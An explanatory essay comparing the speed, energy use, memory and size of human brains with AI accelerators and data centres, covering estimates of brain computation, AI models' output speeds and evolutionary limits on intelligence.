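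Many people feel that their thoughts are much richer than anything they can express. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion", after Elon Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow. They compare it to the feeling that one's whole field of view is sharp, when only the centre is. People could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as if they could have them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain implants would carry only about 10 bits per second.

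That explains why the feeling could be wrong, but doesn't measure what happens inside the brain. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects goals and intentions to form slowly, but accepts that the existing figures come from people using their natural bodies. Whether plans or meanings form faster internally is an open empirical question.

The number of bits also depends on the prior, the probabilities that the observer assigns before the person acts. Speech, for example, carries 13 bits per second at 160 words per minute and 1 bit per character. The table's figure of 39 bits per second comes from a study of 17 languages that ignored much of what makes speech predictable. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that the true rate is lower, and say that their rough estimates are probably right to within a factor of two. They add that such errors are tiny compared with a hundred-million-fold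 gap. That argument supports the gap, but it doesn't show that everyone processes information at one fixed rate.

In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) separated the predictable part of a target's motion, which people can follow with almost no effort, from the surprises they had to correct for. People processed surprises at a higher rate when the task was harder, so low rates on easy tasks may partly reflect how much effort people choose to make.

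### Neurons, or how the brain organises them?

A neuron typically transmits about 2 bits per spike, so one firing 5 times per second matches the typist's 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister say that cortical neurons typically fire a few times per second, but they cite Lennie, who puts the average at only 0.16. At that rate a neuron carries about 0.3 bits per second, so about 30 of the cortex's billions of neurons could match the typist. Carrying a signal is easier than working out the right response to it, but a shortage of signalling capacity clearly isn't what limits people to 10 bits per second.

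Neuron speed affects how long each choice takes, because a choice needs many steps from one neuron to the next. If someone makes three choices per second and each settles 3 bits, the rate is 9 bits per second. Typists press more than three keys per second, probably because they prepare familiar groups of letters as single units. Neurons that worked twice as fast might roughly double the rate. Making several unrelated choices at once could raise it much further, and nothing known about neurons rules that out.

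The low rate is therefore only partly a limit of neural tissue. The part that comes from processing one thing at a time seems to result from how the brain is organised, and evolution might have organised it differently. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, also suspects that evolutionary history is responsible, but he told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit.

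He could be right even if neurons aren't the obstacle. Two trains of thought that shared neurons might interfere with each other, much as items in working memory seem to. Keeping them apart might require separate copies of the circuits for goals, memory and attention, and no one knows which circuits those are or how to make a brain grow a second set.

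## How does digital hardware compare in speed, energy and size?

Engineers can add circuits to a computer by connecting another machine, and each machine already runs far faster than a brain. In a list that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom compares 200 Hz for neurons with 2 gigahertz for microprocessors, a ratio of ten million to one. He also compares the speed of signals in the fastest axons, 120 metres per second, with the speed of light, a ratio of 2.5 million to one. Both ratios are roughly right for the quantities he chose, but comparing other quantities gives very different ratios.

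### A brain, an accelerator and a data centre

NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sells its newest accelerator, the Rubin GPU, in racks of 72. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, uses NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell. The research institute Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company documents. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the power capacity of the site's computing hardware at 946 megawatts (MW). By November 2026, one site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, had overtaken it, with about 1,037 MW (Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026)).

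| | Human brain | One Rubin GPU | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing or clock rate | about 450 Hz in the fastest cortical cells, a few Hz or less on average | 2.38 billion Hz | 1.9 billion Hz |
| Signal speed | 3–6 m/s on long connections | varies with the wire | about 200 million m/s in optical fibre |
| Power | 20 W | 1,800–2,300 W | 946 million W |
| Memory | unknown (12.5 terabytes at one bit per synapse) | 0.288 terabytes | about 115,000 terabytes |
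| Memory bandwidth | no separate memory | 19–22 terabytes per second | about 3.5 million terabytes per second |
| Volume | 1.35 litres | 23 litres, as a share of its rack | about 10 million litres of racks |

The clock rates come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. NVIDIA gave it as 22 terabytes per second in June 2026, but its product page now lists 19.2. Chu and colleagues warned in February that the memory makers were struggling to reach 22.

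The totals for Colossus 2 assume about 440,000 GPUs, the sum of the batches in Epoch AI's timeline. The volumes use the outside dimensions of a Rubin rack (1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres) from GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, and leave out the buildings and cooling equipment.

The brain's memory capacity is the least certain number in the table. Bostrom cites an estimate of one billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which would fit on any phone. The psychologist Thomas Landauer made an estimate of that size in 1986, based on how much people remember. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stored one bit, the total would be 100,000 times as large. Nobody knows how many bits a synapse stores, or how much of that capacity holds anything a person could recall.

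### Spikes and clock ticks

Rubin's clock is about 5 million times as fast as the fastest cells in the human cortex and about 15 billion times as fast as a neuron firing at Lennie's average of 0.16 Hz. But a spike and a clock tick aren't equivalent events, so neither ratio is a good measure of how quickly the two solve problems relative to each other.

A more useful comparison is how long each takes to complete one step that the next step depends on. A neuron takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to make another neuron fire. Rubin's clock ticks 24 million times in 10 milliseconds. One multiplication usually takes several ticks from start to finish, so the chip could do a few million multiplications in that time, each using the result of the one before. Bostrom's ten million is therefore a fair rough figure for sequential steps, although he reached it by a different comparison.

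A neuron does more in one step than a multiplier does, but the chip also performs many operations in parallel. Rubin's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 15 million operations per clock cycle. At 64 bits, the precision that many scientific calculations need, the peak is about a thousand times lower.

### How far light travels while a spike crosses the brain

Light in glass fibre travels at about two thirds of its speed in empty space, or 200 million metres per second. A spike on a typical long connection travels at about 5 metres per second, so the real gap is about 40 million to one, much larger than Bostrom's. The spike takes 30 milliseconds to cross the 15 centimetres from the front of the brain to the back. In that time, light in fibre covers:

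200,000 km/s × 0.03 s = 6,000 km

That is slightly more than the distance from New York to Paris. Even if the spike travelled at 120 metres per second, light would cover 250 kilometres in the same time.

Bostrom also calculates how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal moving at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, which limits a spherical brain to 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system, he gives a limit of 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. A sphere of that volume would be about 1,050 kilometres across, which implies signals at 70 percent of the speed of light, so he seems to have assumed that they travel through optical fibre.

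The human brain doesn't meet this 10-millisecond standard. A signal's round trip across it takes about 60 milliseconds, yet people can still think well enough. With signals travelling at 5 metres per second, a brain that met the standard would be 2.5 centimetres across, with a volume of 8 cubic centimetres.

Processors in the planet-sized computer would tick 24 million times while waiting for a reply from the far side, so they would have to do nearly all their work without one another's results. Real data centres have a milder version of this problem. A signal takes 2.5 microseconds to travel through 500 metres of fibre, not counting switch delays, and Rubin's clock ticks about 6,000 times before it arrives. A spike crosses the brain in only three to six neural steps, so a data centre is far more spread out than a brain relative to the speed of its parts.

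### How many brains a data centre equals in power

At 20 watts each, the number of brains that would use as much power as Colossus 2 is:

946,000,000 W ÷ 20 W = 47 million

Epoch AI says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, which gives a range of 34 to 66 million brains. The 946 MW figure is the computing hardware's maximum draw and excludes cooling. A brain also needs a body, and a resting adult uses about 100 watts in total. The site's power would support about 9.5 million people at rest, still more than the population of New York City.

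A single Rubin GPU uses as much power as 90 to 115 brains. Whether the brain also does more computation per watt is uncertain, because estimates of how much computation it performs differ enormously.

Improvements in hardware have weakened claims that this gap rules out human-level AI. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power use. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) calculated that this implies about 4 × 10^20 operations per second if each takes 25 billionths of a joule, which was typical of computers then in use. By NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin site could do that many 16-bit operations per second with about 250 MW, or 1/40,000 of Krauss's figure. Part of that gain comes from using specialised chips and less precise numbers. As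 Sandberg points out, AI might also do the same mental task with far less computation than a brain uses.

### Heat, clock speed and flat chips

Clock rates rose quickly until the mid-2000s and have stayed at a few gigahertz since. The main reason is heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly:

P = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance that the switching circuits charge, V is the voltage and f is the number of times they switch per second. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as they made transistors smaller, which let them raise the clock rate without producing more heat per square centimetre. Eventually they couldn't lower the voltage much further, because the transistors would have leaked too much current when switched off or become too slow. A faster clock also tends to need a higher voltage, so power rises faster than speed.

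Chip makers now get most of their speed gains by designing chips to do more per clock tick. Rubin does 4-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, but a faster clock accounts for a factor of only 1.25, according to Chu and colleagues' figures. Rubin also has 1.4 times as many processing blocks, and each does twice as much 4-bit arithmetic per tick. Operators can run the chip at 1,800 or 2,300 watts, but the higher setting raises the rack's power use by 20 percent and its performance by much less.

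A Blackwell rack produces 135 kilowatts of heat, according to Lenovo, and liquid carries away about 90 percent of it. If the rack is the same size as a Rubin rack, it produces about 80 watts per litre, compared with 15 in the brain. The heat is far more concentrated on the chip, at roughly 100 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times the level on a kitchen hotplate.

Heat makes it hard to build processors in three dimensions. Engineers already stack memory chips, but a stack of processors would trap heat in its inner layers. A processor therefore has its transistors in a thin layer on one side of a piece of silicon, and most of a rack consists of cooling plates, wiring and supports. Brain tissue produces so little heat that the blood vessels running through it can cool it, and synapses fill its whole depth.

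The brain has about 74 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Each Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, but the rack has only about 20,000 per cubic millimetre in its main processors. Counting every bit of the rack's memory raises the total to almost 400,000, still about 200 times fewer than the brain's synapses. The chip's surface has about 200 million transistors per square millimetre, so silicon is less dense than the brain only when the rest of the rack is included.

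### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. A memory cell that holds one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it in the same state whichever one it was in before, so the cell has fewer possible states than it did. The second law of thermodynamics then requires the surroundings to gain at least a certain amount of heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the amount in 1961:

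E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. The minimum is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit at 300 K (27 °C) and 2.97 × 10^−21 joules per bit at body temperature.

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, Takahashi (2023) uses a figure of about 10^−17 joules for one switching event in a modern computer. That is about 3,500 times the limit, although Takahashi rounds the ratio to 10,000. The figure dates from 2017, so today's transistors are probably somewhat closer to the limit.

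A complete arithmetic operation is much further from the limit, because it uses many transistors and moves data between them. NVIDIA's specifications imply that a 100 MW Rubin site uses about 7 × 10^−14 joules per 4-bit operation, which is 25 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. If each operation erases eight bits, which is about what Takahashi's formula gives for 4-bit numbers, the ratio is still three million.

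How far the brain is from the Landauer limit depends on what counts as erasing a bit. Sandberg assumes that 100 billion neurons fire about once per second and lose one bit per spike. At the limit, this would take 3 × 10^−10 watts, so a 20-watt brain uses about 70 billion times the minimum. If the brain instead loses one bit every time a spike reaches a synapse, the ratio falls to about 70 million, close to Levy and Calvert's figure of 100 million for a neuron's computation. We can't use these ratios to rank brains against chips, because a signal at a synapse and a 4-bit multiplication are different kinds of work. But both brains and chips are so far from the limit that it doesn't explain their present power use.

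The limit also applies only to operations that lose information. In principle, a computer could avoid it with reversible operations, whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs, but nobody has built a practical machine of this kind. Cooling a computer would lower the limit, but unless the surroundings were already cold, refrigeration would use at least as much energy as the lower temperature saved.

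### Moving data takes longer than calculating

Accelerators keep most of their data in memory chips beside the processor, and moving it often takes longer than using it. According to NVIDIA, memory sets the pace when a language model generates text. Suppose a model's parameters fill all 288 gigabytes of one Rubin GPU's memory, and the chip has to read every parameter once to produce each token. At 19.2 terabytes per second, reading them takes:

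288 GB ÷ 19,200 GB/s = 0.015 s

The chip can therefore produce at most 67 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic. With 4 bits per parameter, the memory holds 576 billion parameters. Each parameter requires about two operations per token, and at peak speed the chip does all of these in 33 microseconds, about 1/450 of the time it takes to read the parameters. Operators use the spare arithmetic capacity to generate text for many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters serves all of them. They also divide a model among several chips, which read their shares at the same time.

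In a brain, the synapses that store what a person has learned also process the signals that reach them. A brain therefore avoids this bottleneck, although it still uses much of its energy to carry spikes from place to place.

Delays also arise inside the chip. Its thinnest wires have high resistance, and the time a signal takes to cross a plain wire grows with the square of the wire's length. Engineers add amplifiers at intervals along the wire, which restore the signal much as the nodes in a myelinated axon do. The amplifiers keep the delay proportional to distance, but they take up space and use energy.

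### Growing by adding machines

An individual chip can't grow much, because the equipment that prints chips can expose only about 8 square centimetres at once. Rubin already joins two pieces of silicon of about that size. Operators get more computing power by buying more chips and connecting them.

Data centers have grown very quickly. Workers began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had reached 946 MW. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

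But the connections get slower with distance. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin GPU can read its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, but it exchanges data with the rest of its rack at 3 terabytes per second and with other racks at only 0.45. Twice as many machines will do twice as much work only if programmers can divide the task so that most data stays nearby. Larger brains face a similar problem, since each patch of cortex connects to a smaller fraction of the other patches.

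A brain can't grow in this way. Even if the skull had room, added tissue would have no ready connections to the rest of the brain, because long axons find their targets during development. Machines are also easier to repair. Lenovo advises customers who want next-day repairs to keep spare parts equal to 2 percent of their order, whereas an adult brain replaces few, if any, of the neurons it loses. Software can also be copied exactly, so a company can run a trained model on every suitable machine it adds.

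Growth in hardware still depends on factories and power plants. Chu and colleagues name only three suppliers of the fast memory that accelerators need, and they expected one, Micron, to supply almost none of the memory for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators. The Colossus 2 data center has cost an estimated $35.8 billion, and its computing hardware can draw more than the roughly 800 MW that San Diego uses on average. To get power quickly, the data center's owner installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi.

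Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 data-centre campuses of over 100 MW proposed since early 2021, many of which may never open. It reports that plans for the largest include generating their own power off the grid. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, as much power as 113 million human brains use.

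## Does faster hardware mean faster thinking?

A chip can multiply 47 by 86 in a few billionths of a second, while a person without paper might need ten seconds. That difference is even larger than the ten-million-fold gap between a clock tick and a neuron's step. But a fast computer can be very slow at simulating another machine. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, describes how the programmer Michael Steil and his collaborators simulated the 6502, an early microprocessor, transistor by transistor. Their computer's clock was about a thousand times as fast as the original chip's, yet the simulated chip ran a thousand times slower than the real one.

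How quickly a computer could do what a brain does depends on how many operations it needs to replace one neuron's spike and how long its processor waits for data.

### Counting the operations in a brain

Carlsmith wrote his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do, if someone had the right software. He tried four methods and gave most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates how much computation it takes to model the signals between brain cells:

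synapses × spikes per second × FLOPs per spike = FLOP/s

His low estimate is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and his high one is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. He takes the low firing rates mainly from energy budgets such as Lennie's. One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's voltage. A hundred FLOPs per spike allows for the way the effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and for other details.

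The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The simplest models take about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the ion currents every tenth of a millisecond, takes about a million. With 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for learning, and expects slower chemical signals and non-neuronal cells to add little.

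A few assumptions could push the total far outside this range.

| If this is true | The estimate becomes |
|---|---|
| Neurons fire 10 times per second on average | up to 10^18 |
| Every synapse needs an update each millisecond, even without a spike | at least 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Each neuron is as complex as a small AI network | about 10^21 |
| Only the combined activity of groups of neurons matters | possibly much lower than 10^13 |

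The figure of 10^21 comes from a 2020 study that trained a seven-layer network to predict when one cortical neuron would fire. The network needed about 10^10 FLOP/s. But it was trained on a detailed simulation of a neuron, not a living one, and its success doesn't rule out that a much smaller network could do the same.

Carlsmith finds the reasons for lower estimates stronger. In some recordings, about ten variables describe most of the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons. Counting parts can also badly overestimate the useful work they do. The V100, a GPU common in 2020, has 20 billion transistors, and its clock ticks about a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

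The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. In 1988 Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could replace the retina with 10^9 calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. The limit method uses the brain's power consumption and the Landauer limit to get a ceiling of roughly 10^22 operations per second, which is so high that we can learn little from it about the brain.

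The communication method counts signals instead of arithmetic operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 signals cross the brain's synapses every second. On a benchmark that makes computers follow links through a large random network, supercomputers followed about 1.7 billion links per second for every trillion FLOP/s of computing speed. At that ratio, the brain would match a computer of about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. However, the ratio comes from a handful of machines, mostly from around 2014, and depends on their design.

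Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. The builder learns from the count how many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer.

A Rubin GPU has a peak speed of 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers, which are somewhat less precise than the 8-bit numbers Carlsmith thinks adequate. On his estimates, that equals 3,500 brains if a brain requires 10^13 FLOP/s, 35 brains if it requires 10^15, or about a third of a brain if it requires 10^17. Even 3,500 is far below ten million. A chip with the computing power of 35 brains can't necessarily run one brain 35 times as fast, because it also has to fetch the data.

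### Is the brain slow because slowness saves energy?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI hardware, argues that the brain uses its energy well by running slowly. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* summarises his position, which is that the brain is close to the best practical design for a 10-watt computer and that chips are approaching the same limits from a different direction.

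Cannell's argument starts from the energy needed to move data. A given amount of energy allows a limited number of memory reads, so a designer with 10 watts can have a large memory that the processor reads slowly or a small one that it reads quickly. Cannell estimates that 10 watts can support about 100 terabytes at the brain's speed or 100 megabytes at a chip's speed. Speeding up the large memory takes proportionally more power. A brain that ran a thousand times as fast would need about 10 kilowatts, and one that ran a million times as fast would need about 10 megawatts.

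He also thinks a mind needs a large memory. He estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits over a lifetime and that the brain's synapses can store about the same amount, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. But both numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and people forget most of what they see, so the match is weak evidence.

Existing computers face a version of the same problem. Cannell calculated that a GPU from 2021 could do arithmetic about as fast as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory, so holding a network the size of a brain would take about a thousand GPUs. These GPUs would spend most of their time reading connection strengths, but could use each reading for many copies of the network at once. They could therefore run about a thousand copies, each at the speed of a brain, but not a single copy a thousand times as fast.

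Newer chips don't change this much. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, the combined memory of about 350 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU needs 15 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a network that had to read every connection at every step would run slightly slower than a brain, whose steps take 5 to 10 milliseconds.

Cannell's critics reply that energy is cheap. Ten megawatts would destroy anything the size of a head, but it is only about 1 percent of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw. A computer that drew 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a brain, would use $14 of electricity an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell answers that efficient machines will outcompete wasteful ones. That may be true, but a company that wanted answers sooner could still pay for a wasteful machine.

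The network also doesn't have to read every connection at every step. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* puts the bandwidth needed for 10^14 synapses at 10^14 bytes per second, or one byte per synapse per second. The 350 Rubin GPUs can read about 67 times that much. If synapses receive only 0.1 spikes per second, the GPUs can read about 670 times what is needed. Memory chips fetch scattered bytes much more slowly than long blocks, so the practical gain would be smaller. But AI companies already use a form of this shortcut. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that DeepSeek's largest model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or 3 percent, for each token.

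Cannell's claim that extra GPUs would only produce extra copies is also too strong, because engineers can divide one network among more chips. All the GPUs in Colossus 2 could together read 100 terabytes in about 29 microseconds, which is 175 to 350 times shorter than a neuron's step. Exchanging results among 440,000 chips in that time would be harder.

A machine also doesn't have to work the way a brain does. The brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row when it recognises something, so it has to do a huge amount at each step. One critic compares this to a programmer who has to calculate a sine in two clock ticks, which is only possible by storing a giant table of answers. With 200 ticks, a short program can calculate the sine with almost no memory. There may be ways of thinking that take thousands of steps but far less memory, which evolution couldn't have found because neurons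 are too slow to use them.

The claim that the brain is near the physical limits is the weakest part of the argument. Comparisons with the Landauer limit put the brain tens of millions of times above the minimum, but Cannell puts it within a factor of about ten of a practical minimum. Much of the difference comes from his assumption that a synapse multiplies with 8 bits of precision by letting many charged particles through. Each extra bit takes about four times as many particles, so eight bits take about 65,000 (4^8) and five bits take about 1,000. The measurements he cites put an average synapse at around 5 bits. He replies that the most precise synapses use most of the energy, but a change of three bits still moves the minimum by a factor of 64. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes his numbers, and in the discussion of that post Cannell accepted that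 he should have written "limits for conventional computation". That wording leaves out reversible computers, which he thinks are impractical.

His argument about memory holds up against most of these objections, at least for GPUs. It explains why today's computers can't turn their clock speed directly into speed of thought, but it doesn't show that no machine could.

### Could machines think 10,000 times faster?

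The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that faster hardware could mean faster thinking. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, transistors can switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. A hundred is too low for the fastest neurons, but it is a reasonable figure for how many steps from one neuron to the next can happen in a second. At a billion switches per second, a transistor is ten million times as fast. If replacing one spike takes a thousand transistor operations in a row, the machine is still 10,000 times as fast.

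A thousand sequential operations is a generous allowance for passing on a spike. Rubin's clock ticks a thousand times in 0.42 microseconds, so by this measure Rubin is about 24,000 times as fast as a neuron that takes 10 milliseconds per step. But the calculation leaves out determining whether the neuron should fire. According to the website, it would be surprising if that took well over a thousand sequential transistor operations.

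The Hodgkin-Huxley model is a harsher test. It takes about 120 FLOPs to simulate each tenth of a millisecond, or 12,000 for a 10-millisecond step. If none of these operations can run in parallel and each takes four clock ticks, the chip needs 48,000 ticks. It has 24 million ticks in 10 milliseconds, so it is still 500 times as fast as the neuron. Many of the operations could run in parallel, so the chip's actual advantage would be larger.

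Memory is a bigger problem for the argument. The argument works only if every connection has its own circuit, so that no processor has to wait for data. The usual on-chip memory cell uses six transistors per bit. At 8 bits each, 10^14 synapses would need about 5 × 10^15 transistors, as many as in 14,000 Rubin GPUs, which is about 3 percent of the number of GPUs in Colossus 2. The chips would also have to be close together, because one step at 10,000 times the brain's speed lasts a microsecond, and light in fibre travels only 200 metres in that time. Switches between the chips would use up some of that microsecond.

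So 10,000 is a plausible figure for what transistors could do in a machine designed for the purpose. But complete computers would spend most of their time fetching connection strengths. This casts doubt on the website's further claim that the computing hardware of 2025 would already be enough for digital minds to be overwhelmingly faster than people, if "hardware" means complete computers.

### How fast do AI models produce words?

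The actual speed of AI models is easier to measure because companies already serve them to millions of people. A person speaking at 160 words per minute produces about 3.6 tokens per second, at the usual rate of 0.75 English words per token. A model that produces 100 tokens per second is about 28 times as fast.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Compared with speech |
|---|---|---|---|
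| GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | 52 | 2,340 | 15 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 3,500 | 22 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (maximum reasoning) | 79 | 3,560 | 22 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 10,000 | 62 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 16,100 | 101 times |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 48,400 | 302 times |

The speeds for Astra and Sonnet come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The last three come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a June ranking based on Artificial Analysis's data. The most capable model in the table is also the slowest. Astra scores 53 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, and Sonnet 5 scores 38.

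These speeds are thousands of times lower than expected from the clock rates. They also reflect what companies choose to sell. An operator can serve one user faster by sharing the same chips among fewer users, but each answer then costs more.

### From words to finished work

A fair comparison of speed has to count thinking time for both the model and the person, because most leading models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A 300-word answer is about 400 tokens, which Astra can produce in 8 seconds and a person would take nearly two minutes to say. If the model first produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that adds 200 seconds, and it takes longer than a person who already knew what to say. But if the person also had to think for half an hour, the model would be almost ten times faster.

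Tokens per second is therefore a poor guide to how long a job takes. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* defines output speed as the rate after the model starts sending tokens, so any wait before that doesn't count. Models also differ in how much they write. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in its index of coding tasks. At the speeds in the table, Astra would finish before Sonnet 5 on any task where it needed less than two thirds as many tokens.

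Waiting for other software reduces the advantage further. Suppose a programming task takes a person an hour, including ten minutes waiting for tests that run equally fast for everyone. A model that works 15 times as fast finishes the other 50 minutes of work in 3.3 minutes and the whole task in 13.3, so it is only 4.5 times as fast overall. Even a model that did its own work instantly would still wait ten minutes for the tests, so it would be only six times as fast as the person.

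Errors can remove the speed advantage. If half of the model's attempts fail, it needs two attempts on average, which take 27 minutes. If a person also has to spend 20 minutes checking each attempt, the total is 67 minutes, longer than the person would have taken alone. More reliable models and automatic checks would restore most of the advantage, so the speed ratio could change quickly even if the chips stayed the same.

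Minutes per finished task is a better measure than output speed, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports both. To compare models with people, though, researchers would have to time people on the same tasks and count only the correct results.

The game of Go allows a rough comparison of learning speeds. Cannell notes that a professional player trains for about ten years, while DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached champion level in about 30 hours, nearly 3,000 times as fast. He estimates that chips are about a million times as fast as neurons, which would have cut ten years to five minutes if the program had learned as much from each step as a person does. AlphaZero also had many chips playing games in parallel, so the speed of a single chip explains only part of its lead. Go suits a computer unusually well because the program can play against itself and learn the result at once.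 An AI system doing chemistry would have to wait for each reaction to finish.

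## Why has evolution not made people more intelligent already?

Natural selection has acted on neurons for over half a billion years, and more intelligent people presumably had some advantage for most of human history. If no better brain has evolved, perhaps neurons can't do much better. In that case, drugs or edited genes could at most bring other people closer to the most intelligent people alive today.

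### A model of the best possible brain

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick concluded that the brain is at or near the information-processing limit for any system made of neurons. They treated the brain as a device that compares each new signal with everything it has stored, and defined intelligence roughly as the amount of memory it can search per second. They assumed that every synapse stores something and that signals take 2 milliseconds to cross a synapse and travel along axons at 10 metres per second.

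If each neuron connects to I others, a signal can reach all M synapses in this number of steps:

P = log M / log I

More connections mean fewer steps but also more axons, so the brain has to be larger and signals take longer to cross it. The table applies the model to a brain with 10^15 synapses. It starts from the model's width of 10 centimetres for a brain with 10,000 connections per neuron. The width then grows with the cube root of the number of axons, as in the model.

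| Connections per neuron | Steps | Time at synapses | Time to cross the brain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 0.6 ms | 100 ms |
| 100 | 7.5 | 15 ms | 2 ms | 17 ms |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 ms | 5 ms | 15 ms |
| 10,000 | 3.75 | 7.5 ms | 10 ms | 18 ms |
| 100,000 | 3 | 6 ms | 22 ms | 28 ms |
| 10^15 (everything to everything) | 1 | 2 ms | 46 seconds | 46 seconds |

The total hardly changes between 100 and 10,000 connections. When Cochrane and colleagues also varied axon speed, from 1 to 400 metres per second, they again found a broad plateau and placed the human brain 20 to 30 percent below the highest point.

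Faster axons help little in this model. Doubling their speed takes about four times the volume, which makes the brain 1.59 times as wide. Signals travel twice as fast over 1.59 times the distance, so the brain can do only 26 percent more in a given time. Cochrane and colleagues calculate that the extra blood vessels would reduce this gain to about 15 percent.

Some of the paper's inputs are wrong. It puts the brain's power use at 50 watts instead of 20, and repeats the myth that people use less than 10 percent of their mental capacity. The model also leaves out the longer axons that a larger brain needs, so it understates the resources that extra connections require.

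The model's definition of intelligence is a more serious problem, because it deliberately leaves out how well the brain chooses a response from what it finds in memory. By this measure almost everyone is about equally intelligent, since people's synapses and axons work at much the same speed. The model must therefore leave out most of what separates a great physicist from an average student. Even if we accept the definition, the model rules out only a very large gain. Cochrane and colleagues argue that genetic engineering couldn't make people ten times better at processing information, because it would have to improve axons, synapses, the length of spikes and the blood supply all at once.

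### Improvements that offset themselves

The science writer Douglas Fox made a similar case in Scientific American in 2011, using interviews with neuroscientists instead of a single model. Enlarging the brain lengthens its paths, making axons faster takes up more room, and shrinking neurons makes them noisier. A fourth option is to add long-distance connections.

These connections seem to matter for intelligence. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel's group found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. Edward Bullmore's group found that among 29 healthy people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. But if the brain grew and its two halves stayed equally well connected, without longer delays, the bundle of axons between them would have to thicken very quickly. According to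 the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski, the thicker bundle would push the halves apart and cancel any improvement.

Fox's argument assumes that brains keep their present ion channels and basic layout. The biologist Heinrich Reichert thinks evolution can do little to change these, and compares the task to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Gerhard Roth adds that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different brains, but that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory share the same basic arrangement. This similarity may mean that there is little room for improvement. However, it is better evidence about how circuits are arranged than about how many a brain should have, since bees and people have vastly different numbers of them.

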